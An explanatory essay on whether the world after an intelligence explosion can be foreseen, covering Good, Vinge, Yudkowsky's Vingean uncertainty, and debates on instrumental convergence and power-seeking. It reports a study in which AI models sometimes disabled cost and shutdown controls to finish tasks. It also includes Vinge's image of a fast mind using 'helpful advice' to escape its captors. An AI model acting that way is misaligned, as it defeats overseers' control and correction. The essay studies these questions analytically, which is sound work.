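# Can the world after an intelligence explosion be understood in advance, and how do people respond to a transformation they cannot foresee?

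## What an intelligence explosion is, and why some say nothing can be known beyond it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway process in which intelligent machines design still more intelligent machines. If it ran its course, it would produce superintelligence, a mind that far surpasses the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge named the resulting upheaval the Singularity. Many people who write about it also claim that nobody living before the Singularity can know what the world after it will be like. This claim is called the event horizon thesis, after the boundary of a black hole, past which an outside observer can see nothing.

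Definitions of an intelligence explosion often include no claim about what people can foresee. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, defines it as a rapid increase in intelligence to far above human levels, as each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent systems in turn. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a sceptical philosophy paper, breaks such a hypothesis into a quantity, a claim that the quantity will grow at an accelerating rate, and a claim that this growth will bring a discontinuity in human history. A discontinuity can be quite foreseeable. People who live below a failing dam, for example, know roughly what will happen when it breaks. So the event horizon thesis needs a separate argument from the one for the explosion itself.

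### Good's argument for the explosion

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1965), gave the argument its classic form. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

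"Unquestionably" is too strong, because the ability of a machine to design a better one doesn't settle how much better the new machine will be or how hard the next step will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, stated the missing condition, which is that each improvement has to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Call that average k. One improvement leads to k more, those lead to k², and the total is 1 + k + k² + k³ + ... If k is 0.9, the total approaches ten improvements and the process dies out. If k is 1.1, the fiftieth round of further improvements alone adds about 117, and only physical limits stop the growth. Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear chain reaction, which follows the same arithmetic.

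Good's definition doesn't set a value for k, and k need not stay constant. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 1998 that it should tend to fall, because people usually make the easiest improvements first. Students get smarter as they learn how to learn, but teachers cover the most valuable concepts first, and the payoff from further schooling eventually drops. Computers made engineers much more capable for decades, but Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, didn't accelerate because the design problems also got harder.

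Good admitted that he did not know how later machines would work internally. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but machines would design its successors, and of those he wrote, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He was still very confident about what such machines would mean for people, claiming that human survival depends on building one early.

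For decades the intelligence explosion was mostly a thought experiment. As of December 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research, which is a partial version of Good's loop. It has also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind says humanity is in its foothills.

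### Vinge's wall

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) credited Good with capturing the essence of the runaway but thought he had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

Vinge thought a superhuman mind would cause the Singularity, however that mind came about. He listed four routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. He didn't count fast technical progress without such a mind as a Singularity, because it would give people a glut of riches that they never properly absorb. He also didn't mean that anything becomes infinite, as the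 mathematical sense of the word suggests. In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Max More quotes him as explaining that once creatures smarter than humans exist, the human race is no longer at centre stage, and other intelligences drive the world.

Vinge's main argument for expecting such a large change is a comparison with the rise of humankind. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try everything out in the real world. Humans can run "what if" simulations in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that run such simulations at much higher speeds would open a gap like the one between humans and the lower animals. Vinge called the result "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He offered only the same analogy for what would happen a month or two later.

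The analogy supports a claim about size and speed much better than a claim about knowledge. For the latter, Vinge turned to the experience of his fellow novelists. He reported that more and more writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to tell specific stories about what technology may do, felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations reached the unknowable in the near future. Even an interplanetary empire seemed like something only post-humans would live to see.

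A novelist has to imagine the future in unusual detail. A story about a superhuman character must show its motives, conversation and daily life. Someone who only wants to know whether humans will still be alive, or who will own the factories, needs far less detail. The writers' trouble is evidence that people cannot picture life past the Singularity, but it doesn't settle whether they can say anything true about it.

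Vinge also made a better argument, which distinguishes two kinds of superhuman mind. The first, which he called weak superhumanity, is a human mind that runs faster. He asked readers to imagine being confined by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. One week for the masters would be about 19,000 years for the prisoner, enough time to devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. Strong superhumanity would be more than a faster human mind. Vinge illustrated the difference by imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed. It seems doubtful that even a thousand years of living as a dog would add up to any human insight.

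Weak superhumanity, a human-like mind that runs very fast, gives little reason to think that the world after an intelligence explosion is unknowable. Such a mind would produce far more results than anyone else, but it would reach them by familiar means, and a patient person could in principle follow its work. The case for unknowability has to rest on strong superhumanity, a mind as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a dog's. Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence wrongly used the weak model, but he conceded that it is hard to say precisely what the strong kind would be like.

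He nevertheless guessed that strongly superhuman minds would communicate at variable bandwidths, some far higher than speech or writing. They could copy and merge pieces of the self, and a self could grow or shrink to fit the problem at hand. If those guesses are any good, we can know at least a little in advance about the world after an intelligence explosion.

### Three ideas under one name

By 2007 people were using "Singularity" for several ideas, and Yudkowsky complained that they were mixing them together. He sorted the ideas into three schools and stated a modest core claim and a strong claim for each.

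The school of accelerating change, whose best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technological change feeds on itself. Change is faster today than it was 500 years ago, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much is coming. The school's strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so people can predict with fair precision when a technology such as AI will arrive.

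Yudkowsky named Vinge as the advocate of the event horizon school. The school holds that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, so once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will be different in kind, and much weirder than science fiction full of shiny gadgets. Its stronger claim is that the future after superhuman intelligence is absolutely unpredictable. To know what a superhuman mind would do, the argument goes, a person would have to be at least as smart, just as predicting the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue takes a player of Deep Blue's level.

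Yudkowsky put himself and Good in the intelligence explosion school. This school argues that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, the loop runs away, as when k is above 1. Progress then moves at the speed of transistors rather than neurons and reaches superintelligence before hitting physical limits.

A person can consistently believe all three core claims, that change is accelerating, that smarter minds will make the future strange, and that intelligence can be used to create more intelligence, but the strong versions of these claims conflict. Suppose someone extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make a forecast for 2099. The strong event horizon claim implies that this is hopeless, because it requires predicting what minds far better than one's own will do. The strong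 explosion claim implies that the forecast underestimates progress, which would speed up sharply once machines did the research.

Yudkowsky spelled out those two clashes, but a third matters more here. The strong explosion claim is itself a forecast that smarter-than-human minds will keep improving themselves and become vastly more powerful than people. If the future after such minds appear were absolutely unpredictable, nobody could justify that forecast. Good and Vinge are usually presented together as founders of a single idea, yet nobody can consistently hold the strong forms of both the explosion thesis and the event horizon thesis.

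### The 1998 exchange

Vinge had by then softened his own position under pressure. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson describes trying to get the idea properly examined after years of discussion that ranged too widely to settle anything. He invited 34 people to comment, including Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Thirteen did, but Good and Minsky did not. Vinge replied, and for two weeks in September 1998 everyone debated the idea on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology.

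In earlier conversations, people had mostly doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human's. Vinge found it odd that these respondents mostly accepted that this was possible and instead disputed the claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ideas within the concept of the Singularity: extremely fast technological development, the creation of superhuman AI, and a point past which people can predict nothing "except maybe what we can deduce directly from physics". Vinge seemed to believe all three, but the first two could come true without the third, which Bostrom doubted. Bostrom also pointed out that if nobody can anticipate how present actions affect the world after the Singularity, nobody has a reason to try to make it go well.

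Others worried that calling the post-Singularity world unknowable discouraged inquiry. Anders Sandberg, another of the commentators, had complained that many discussions stop at the statement that nothing about that world is predictable, much as religious believers stop at the will of God. Hanson called the word "unknowable" a mental block for many smart people and pointed out that Vinge himself liked to think about what the world would be like afterwards. He asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who scolded others for trying to do the same.

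In reply, Vinge reduced his position to two points: that superhuman intelligence could plausibly be created if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

This claim is much weaker than "unknowable" because it is a comparison and allows for degrees. It also covers only forms of progress, not other things a person might want to know about the world, such as whether humans still exist. One well-founded forecast about the post-Singularity world would refute "unknowable", but even a hundred would be compatible with "less understandable" if they were harder to make, or less detailed, than forecasts about steam engines used to be.

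Hanson accepted the new wording almost at once. He wrote that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally, though Vinge for some reason still liked the word, and that the refined version was hard to object to. Hanson now saw the dispute as one about timing. He thought most thoughtful people would grant that a billion years of further technology could produce a world that is very difficult to envision today, but Vinge was suggesting that this might happen within a few years of the first superhuman machines. By 16 September Hanson had lost patience with this too, and concluded that Vinge seemed to mean little more by "singularity" than that big changes will come when superhumans do.

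That is a bit harsh, but it identifies a real problem. Almost nobody denies the mild claim, and it gives no reason to stop asking questions. The strong claim would give one, but Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" for it, only an intuition that he still felt. He had also come to see more merit in the opposing view. Perhaps the self-aware part of a superhuman would be no deeper than a human mind, but would be supported by enormously powerful unconscious processes. Such a being would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition, which Vinge called "fairly imaginable". He even said that if the transition was slow, speculating about superhumans would be a matter of life and death.

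Vinge (1998) still preferred the word "singularity" to "horizon". In *Singularity*, a message that Hanson forwarded to the list on 19 September, he explained that people had met technological horizons before and that the human mind had been flexible enough to cope, but that this change would very likely be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. He compared it to an embryo growing into a child. The child contains everything the embryo was, he said, but "horizon" seems the wrong word for what lies between them. He agreed that a person who became greater than human would see only a horizon, which recedes as one approaches it. Even in its strongest form, then, the claim is about what unaugmented humans can foresee from where they are now.

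### Four questions inside one

Some of the confusion in 1998 came from words such as "unknowable" and "understandable", which cover at least four abilities. A person can have some of these without the others. The physicist Michael Nielsen, one of the thirteen, took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable" and argued against the claim in that sense, but remarked near the end that understanding something does not always make it predictable.

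*Prediction* is the ability to assign better than uninformed probabilities to what will happen. It does not require certainty. In Nielsen's example, nobody could be sure who would win the 1996 American presidential election between Bill Clinton and Bob Dole, but the available information justified a very high probability for Clinton. In a truly unpredictable future, nobody would have grounds to favour any possibility over another.

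*Comprehension* is the ability to follow a correct explanation of an event, whether given before or after it happens. *Imaginative grasp* is an intuitive sense of what something is like, beyond a correct description of it. *Evaluation* is judging whether an outcome would be good or bad, and for whom.

These already differ in ordinary cases. The bat in the table comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued in 1974 that a person with a complete account of a bat's sonar would still not know what using it is like for the bat.

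| Case | Prediction | Comprehension | Imaginative grasp | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An election with the polls exactly level | No better than a coin toss | Yes | Yes | Yes: voters know which result they want |
| The next move of a chess engine far stronger than any human | Often not | Usually, after analysis | Partly: people know what choosing a move is like for them | Yes: the move is good for the engine's side |
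| A bat's experience of sonar | Yes, for what the bat will detect and how it will turn | Yes, for the mechanism | No | Doubtful: it is hard to say how pleasant or unpleasant it is |
| A proof of millions of steps, found and checked by computer | Yes: nobody will turn up a counterexample | Each step, but not the whole | Little: no feel for why the theorem is true | Yes: mathematicians can safely build on it |

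Everyone understands the election, but nobody can predict its result. The theorem is sure to remain true, even though no human can hold its proof in mind. In the case of the chess engine, people understand the move only after it has been played. Similarly, a world transformed by superintelligence might make sense to the people living in it, even if nobody could have foreseen it.

The arguments for Vinge's wall also concern different abilities. The science fiction writers had trouble imagining what lay beyond it. The Deep Blue comparison is about predicting particular moves. The example of a dog's mind, which gains no human insight however fast it runs, is about comprehension. Each may be a good argument, but together they do not make a single case for "unknowable", because showing that people lack one of these abilities does not show that they lack the others. Bostrom made a version of this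 point in 1998. If superintelligent machines were going to fill the universe with as much pleasure as it could hold, a person today could know this and still have no idea what such pleasure would feel like. The machines would be inscrutable in that one respect, but people could still usefully predict a good deal of what they did.

Evaluation gets the least attention of the four, although Vinge raised it himself at the end of the 1993 essay. He wrote that even in the kindest version of the future, the new era would be "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame assumes isolated, unchanging minds with only narrow channels between them, and minds that copy and merge would not be like that. He still thought that some notions of ethics would apply, and he saw a glimmer of one in a rule he remembered from Good, that you should treat your inferiors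 as you would be treated by your superiors. His doubt about good and evil depends on a forecast, since he had to describe the minds of the new era in some detail before he could argue that the old standards would not fit them.

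## Predicting the results of a mind whose moves cannot be predicted

The strong event horizon thesis, that the future after superhuman intelligence is absolutely unpredictable, rests mainly on the argument that Yudkowsky summarised in 2007. Spelled out in full, it goes like this:

1. Superhuman minds will shape events after an intelligence explosion.
2. To know what a mind will do, a person has to be at least as smart as that mind.
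3. So people can't predict the future that superhuman minds will shape.

It's reasonable to grant that superhuman minds will shape events. But "what a mind will do" can mean either the actions it takes or the results it brings about. Predicting the actions takes something close to equal intelligence, but the conclusion is about the results, which can often be predicted with less.

The true part of the argument is that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, calls this Vinge's Principle in an article of that name. The proof is that anyone who always knew where Deep Blue would move could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. So when programmers write a program that plays better than they do, they give up the ability to foresee its moves.

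The principle has limits. A perfect tic-tac-toe player doesn't surprise people, because they can play perfectly too. A reader of the Arbital article also objected that a person could work through all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper and so predict every move. That's true in theory, but Deep Blue examined up to about 200 million positions a second. At one position a second, a person would need more than six years to reproduce one second of the machine's work at top speed.

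The proof also leaves room for predictions that are inexact or only sometimes right. Suppose a good player can guess the engine's next move 40% of the time in positions with 20 legal moves. That is eight times better than chance, but the player will still lose. So "absolutely unpredictable" is an exaggeration even for actions.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Someone who can't predict a chess player's moves may still be able to predict who will win. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines watching the world champion Garry Kasparov play Mr. G, an ordinary grandmaster. An amateur can't tell such players apart by their moves and would guess the same next move for either. But the amateur can sensibly believe that Kasparov is better. Believing this means expecting him to win, so a loss would count against the belief.

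White has 20 legal moves at the start of a chess game. Suppose a novice has no idea which one Deep Blue will choose and gives each a 5% chance. Now imagine a second player, RandomBlue, that picks its moves at random according to the novice's forecast. The novice's 5% figures are well calibrated for both players, meaning that events given a 5% chance happen 5% of the time. Yet if each machine plays a strong club player, the novice should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

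The chance of winning is the sum, over all possible moves, of the chance that the machine plays a move times the chance of winning if it does. Here is the calculation with made-up but plausible numbers for the novice's beliefs.

| | Deep Blue | RandomBlue |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of each of the 20 moves | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of winning after any one of them | 99% | 1% |
| Chance of winning overall | 20 × 0.05 × 0.99 = 99% | 20 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 1% |
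| What a strange move suggests | It saw something the novice missed | It has probably blundered |

To see why the same move is so much better when Deep Blue plays it, suppose that only three of the 20 moves at each turn are good, and the novice can't tell which. Deep Blue plays one of the three every time. RandomBlue does so 15% of the time, so its chance of playing a good move ten times in a row is about six in a billion. So the novice can infer that a move is probably good when Deep Blue plays it, but not when RandomBlue does.

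Being unsure what a smarter agent will do but confident about the result is called Vingean uncertainty. It is a slightly odd state, because the moves of a chess game fully determine its result. A perfect reasoner who gave 5% to every move in every position would have to multiply those forecasts out over the whole game, and would conclude that Deep Blue plays like RandomBlue and loses. To avoid this, the perfect reasoner would work out which moves are good and expect Deep Blue to play those. The novice can do neither calculation, since 40 turns with 20 options each already give about 10⁵² sequences for one side. *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the companion site to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, explains the gap in the same way. The rules of chess determine which positions are winning, but nobody can see everything that follows from them,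 and a stronger player sees more than a weaker one.

Good calibration is easy to achieve here. Commenters on *Expected creative surprises*, another of Yudkowsky's posts, pointed out that someone who gives even odds on a coin that lands heads 99% of the time is also calibrated in this sense. But the example still works if the novice knows something. That post used a player that drew its moves from Yudkowsky's best guesses about Kasparov, and it too would have been much weaker than Kasparov.

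Stronger minds have often surprised chess players since then. Former world champion Viswanathan Anand, quoted in ChessBase's *Machine creativity*, had to learn from computers that many moves he thought ugly were very strong.

### What the forecaster has to know

The same thing happens outside games with fixed rules like chess. In Yudkowsky's best-known example, a friend drives him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, and three choices at each of twelve intersections would give 531,441 possible routes. But he knows before he gets in the car that it will end up at the airport.

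One commenter thought this unimpressive, because a pinball also takes an unpredictable path and reliably drops into the hole at the bottom, and gravity isn't intelligent. Another gave the good answer that a forecaster can predict the pinball by adding up the chances of each bounce, but has to know what a person is trying to do to predict Kasparov's win or the friend's arrival. A third compared the driver to a thermostat set to 20°C. Nobody can say when the heating will switch on next Tuesday, because that depends on the weather and on who is in the room, but the temperature is easy to predict. This comparison seems right, and it makes the phenomenon less mysterious. The system takes whatever action will correct for circumstances, so the actions vary and the result stays the same.

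Yudkowsky says he has to know that the friend wants to get his passenger to the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city well enough. In general, this kind of forecast depends on three conditions, any of which may not hold. The forecaster has to know the mind's goal, the mind has to be able to reach it, and success has to be defined well enough that predicting it tells people what they want to know.

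Confidence that a player will win can't reasonably exceed confidence in the player's ability. Deep Blue won its 1997 match against Kasparov by 3.5–2.5, according to *Chess and Informatics*, so a 99% forecast that it would win each game would have been far too high. Yudkowsky made a similar mistake. *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016) discusses how a superhuman Go program seems to play games that look even until it wins. He posted it while AlphaGo was winning its third game against a top professional. AlphaGo lost the fourth, and he added a note that the loss had at least partially invalidated the post.

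**Goals.** Deep Blue's programmers had good reason to believe it was trying to win because, as *Vingean reflection* describes, they could reason about how it searched through possible games. Developers who train an AI system instead of writing its rules have less evidence of what it is trying to do. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Its designers would have predicted the wrong result even though they knew what they had trained it to do.

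Greater intelligence makes this kind of error worse. A weak agent with a slightly wrong goal does slightly wrong things, but a very capable one may pursue that goal far enough to produce very wrong results. *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* argues on similar grounds that keeping an AI safe requires more precise predictions of its goals or actions as it grows more capable. A forecast based on an agent's goal also holds only as long as the agent keeps that goal.

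**Rivals.** When a chess engine that can beat any human plays a copy of itself, a spectator can predict that neither copy will give away its queen for nothing, but not which one will win. People would be in a similar position with several superintelligences whose goals conflicted, except that these could also strike bargains or fight wars that left every side worse off. Even if people knew what each one wanted, they could not tell from that alone which goal would prevail, or whether any would.

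An agent may succeed in a way nobody pictured. In *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), Yudkowsky calls an agent uncontainable when people can't hold all its possible strategies in their own minds. A chess program is uncontainable to a novice only on the board, because the novice knows it won't reach out and knock the board over. An agent is *strongly* uncontainable when it relies on facts people don't have, so they wouldn't recognise its plan as a good one if they saw it. Someone in the 11th century could understand cooling a house by running river water over its surfaces, but wouldn't see from a sketch of an air conditioner that it could do the same job.

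Predicting that a system will achieve its goal may settle one fact about the future and leave everything else open. This matters little for an air conditioner, where the forecaster correctly predicts a cool house, or for chess, where a win is nearly all that anyone wants to know about. But Thorstad quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as fast as possible, and within weeks it gives every living person tumours so that it can run medical trials. A forecaster who predicted that it would find a cure would be right about the goal but would have missed the most important consequence.

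The most serious limit on the airport argument is that the passenger knows much more than the destination. He also knows that his friend won't drive along the pavement to save time, because the friend cares about pedestrians as well as the flight. To forecast what a superintelligence will do, we would also need to know what it cares about, and knowing that it is intelligent doesn't tell us that.

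### When nobody knows the goal

Even a mind with an unknown goal may be partly predictable, because widely different goals can lead to very similar strategies. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* introduces the idea in its title with the example of explorers who find a huge alien machine strung with superconducting cables. They don't know what it is for, but they can tell that someone designed it, because carrying electricity without waste helps with a great many purposes. Bostrom's list of strategies that serve many goals includes staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming smarter, developing technology and acquiring resources. An agent needs energy whether it is making paperclips or calculating the digits of pi, and it can do neither if someone has switched it off.

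The inference is only about what is likely. *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make paperclips *without* superconductors. That agent won't use superconducting cables, however useful they are.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow makes the more general objection that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him with many aims, but he won't try to become one because trying would take too much time and probably fail. He then asks what we could predict about Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In a one-off decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two options, even if one brings resources or survival.

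With three or more options, Sia does lean towards those that leave less to chance. Suppose one option leads for certain to a single outcome, while another spreads its chances evenly over four. If Sia's liking for each outcome is an independent random draw, the certain option is worth one draw and the other is worth the average of four. An average of four varies half as much as a single draw, so the certain option is more likely to be the best, and also more likely to be the worst. The lean is modest in one of Gallow's illustrations with three options, where Sia's chances of choosing each are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

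Gallow also finds that Sia tends to protect her present desires and, in decisions with several stages, to keep more choices open. He finds no general tendency to seek survival or resources. If Sia is disruptive, her survival may leave more to chance than her death.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original idea. He measures power by the range of outcomes, with their probabilities, that an agent can bring about. An agent that survives can still get whatever would have happened if it had died, by doing nothing, and it usually has other options as well. An agent also keeps its existing options, and usually gains others, when it receives information it gives up nothing to get, because it can always ignore that information. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose a position that offers everything another does and more, and is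 almost certain to choose it if it expands the options in every direction.

Gallow and Tarsney differ partly over what counts as an outcome. Gallow lets Sia care about her own actions as well as their consequences, so being alive and doing nothing is a different outcome from being dead, and she may prefer either. Tarsney's theorems cover only final outcomes. He admits that an aversion to seeking power would weaken his strongest result, but suggests that if people know nothing about an agent, such an aversion is no more likely than an attraction to power.

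Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other three are then equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the others can avoid it for certain in the first position, but has a 1/6 chance of getting it in the second. An agent that wants only one outcome has a 1/3 chance of getting it in the first position and a 1/2 chance in the second. Which position is more powerful therefore depends on what the agent wants.

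This problem shrinks as an agent gets close to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome it likes. Almost any goal is easier to achieve from that position, so Tarsney expects convergence to be most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute power. Convergence may predict little in a world of many rival agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life. Such a world also makes it hard to predict which goals will prevail.

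Thorstad objects that the usefulness of power doesn't show that agents would seek it whatever else they had to sacrifice, which an argument that AI will disempower humanity has to show. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that even if staying switched on serves one of an agent's goals, it may not serve its goals as a whole.

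Thorstad also attacks a mathematical argument for convergence. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, on most ways of assigning rewards, an agent does better by keeping its options open. Shutdown is a single state with no way out, so under most rewards the agent does better to avoid it. Thorstad replaces that state with Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent can wander about counting sheep but which it can never leave. By the same theorem, under most rewards the agent now does better to go to Dreamland. If this correctly predicts what an intelligent agent would do, designers have an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless. If it doesn't, because the agent would see that Dreamland amounts to shutdown, only with more states, then counting options was already a poor guide to its behaviour.

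That is a strong objection to treating random rewards as a forecast of what trained systems will want. It does less damage to the case against total unpredictability, which requires only predictions somewhat better than uninformed guesses, not agents that seize power no matter what. Even the modest biases Gallow describes are forecasts about a mind whose desires nobody knows. Tarsney says a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics of their own work on AI risk, still hold that convergence suggests AI systems will seek power and self-preservation.

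Other critics question the inference from an agent's goals to the means it will pursue. Sharadin (2024) argues that this inference depends on what it is to "promote" a goal, and that neither of the two main kinds of philosophical account of promotion supports the alarming conclusions. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the means to it. A commenter on the paper thought this was a dispute about words, and that the agents to worry about are those that want something the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder. Gandhi would have refused a pill that made him a willing killer. This reply works for agents that care about the future in that way, but it doesn't show that every intelligent agent will, so forecasters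 need evidence that a superintelligence would keep its goals.

Existing systems now provide some evidence. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten AI models seven realistic office and computing tasks, each with an approved procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a model had to save a training run that was about to be stopped to cut costs. It could export the work and request an extension, or disable the cost and shutdown controls. Each task had eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times.

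The models took such shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%, and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of the cases. Blocking the approved route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while stressing that success was critical had no comparable effect. That fits the idea that agents take such shortcuts when their goal requires them. But even with the approved route blocked, the models followed the rules in most runs, so predicting a shortcut just because it was useful would usually have been wrong. These models are far from superintelligent, and their developers trained them to follow instructions, which gives them the kind of competing aim that keeps Thorstad from robbing banks.

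## Whether humans could understand a superintelligence if it were explained to them

Even if nobody can predict what a superintelligence will do, a patient person might be able to follow its reasons once someone explained them. But humans might also be unable to understand those reasons, however good the explanation. People who expect this usually compare humans to animals, which understand little of human life.

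### Goldfish and insects

Vinge wrote that people would be as "permanently clueless" about posthumans, beings who have become more than human, as goldfish are about people. Others compare people to ants or other insects. The argument is that a goldfish can't understand human life, however long it watches, because people are so much more intelligent, and that people couldn't understand a superintelligence for the same reason.

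The programmer Hal Finney criticized the comparison with insects on the Extropians list in 1998. He pointed out that insects probably don't understand anything, so their failure to understand humans is little evidence about creatures that do understand things. For a fairer comparison, he looked at what insects have in place of understanding. A butterfly has a built-in model of the world that lets it find flowers, avoid predators and rest when it needs to. Finney thought this model works as well on humans as on everything else. Butterflies flee from large animals, which saves some of them from people with nets, while fleas, lice and cockroaches have thrived by living with humans. By analogy, people could draw some simple and correct conclusions about posthumans whose mental life was far beyond anything they could imagine.

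This is a good reply to the claim that posthumans would be unpredictable, but it doesn't show that humans could understand them, since a flea has no idea what a human is. It is also less comforting than it sounds, because a butterfly's instincts don't warn it that a farmer plans to plough up its meadow, and people would want to know about a similar threat to themselves.

In the same exchange, Hanson replied that goldfish don't understand people because they can't understand anything abstractly, and that the size of the gap has little to do with it. Theories of language, logic and computation all distinguish sharply between restricted systems, which can do a few fixed things, and general ones, which can express a huge range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results. Humans are general systems. In his view, whether one mind can understand another therefore depends mainly on whether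 it can think abstractly at all and how much it knows about minds. Hanson accepted that the best account of future minds might need concepts that nobody has yet, but he saw little reason to think those concepts couldn't be explained to people.

The goldfish analogy is flawed because a goldfish is much less intelligent than a person and also lacks abstract thought altogether, and either difference could explain why it understands so little. An adult knows and can work out far more than a ten-year-old, but both think abstractly, and the adult can explain many things to the child. Nobody knows whether a person facing a superintelligence would be more like the goldfish or the child. Vinge's description of strong superhumanity, a mind as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a dog's, assumes a further difference in kind, like the one between having abstract thought and lacking it.

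There may be things people can't conceive of, just as a goldfish can't conceive of what it is missing. Nobody can rule this out, but the goldfish analogy was supposed to give a reason to believe it, and it shows only that it is possible. Another contributor to the 1998 discussion imagined a mind to which our most advanced theorems are as obvious as the counting numbers are to us. He thought this mind would start a long way ahead, but that a person with enough time and curiosity could follow it to more advanced theorems. He compared the difference to that between a computer with four kilobytes of memory and one with sixteen megabytes. A computer and a wristwatch differ in kind, and he regarded the belief that there is another such difference above the human level as a matter of faith.

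### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, argues that people are universal explainers, meaning that they can in principle understand anything that can be explained. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, he applies this to the worry that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can think about anything a person can, might come to see people as people see insects. He argues that all thinking is a form of computation, and that any computer with a universal set of elementary operations can carry out the computations of any other. A person with a pencil and enough paper can work through any program one step at a time. He concludes that human brains can think anything an AGI can, limited only by speed and memory, and that technology can add more of both.

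In *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview by Patel, Deutsch answers an argument about hardware from the astronomer Martin Rees. Apes can't comprehend quantum mechanics, and Rees thinks aliens might similarly comprehend something that people never could, because alien brains are adapted to concepts that ours are not. Deutsch replies that a specialised piece of brain just sends signals to the other pieces, so an artificial device that sent the same signals would do the same job. He says someone born without the circuits for love could feel it with such a device, and that the same goes for any concept an alien might have.

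The rest of the argument is about software. Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that people create knowledge by guessing at explanations and then criticising the guesses. If that is the only way to create explanations, a superintelligence has to use it too, though it may guess faster and criticise better.

Patel objected that many people don't seem to be universal explainers. By his figures, 21–24% of Americans score at the lowest level of an adult literacy survey, where people can't reliably add up a bank deposit slip. Patel asked whether they could learn to explain quantum computing, and Deutsch said they could, apart from those with brain damage. He compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to learn it, and to his own relatives, who had to emigrate and quickly picked up languages they had never wanted to speak. Patel then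 cited the IQ scores of identical twins adopted by different families, which have a correlation of about 0.8. This suggests that something physical is involved. Deutsch answered that the cause could be something about how parents treat such children that no researcher has thought to measure.

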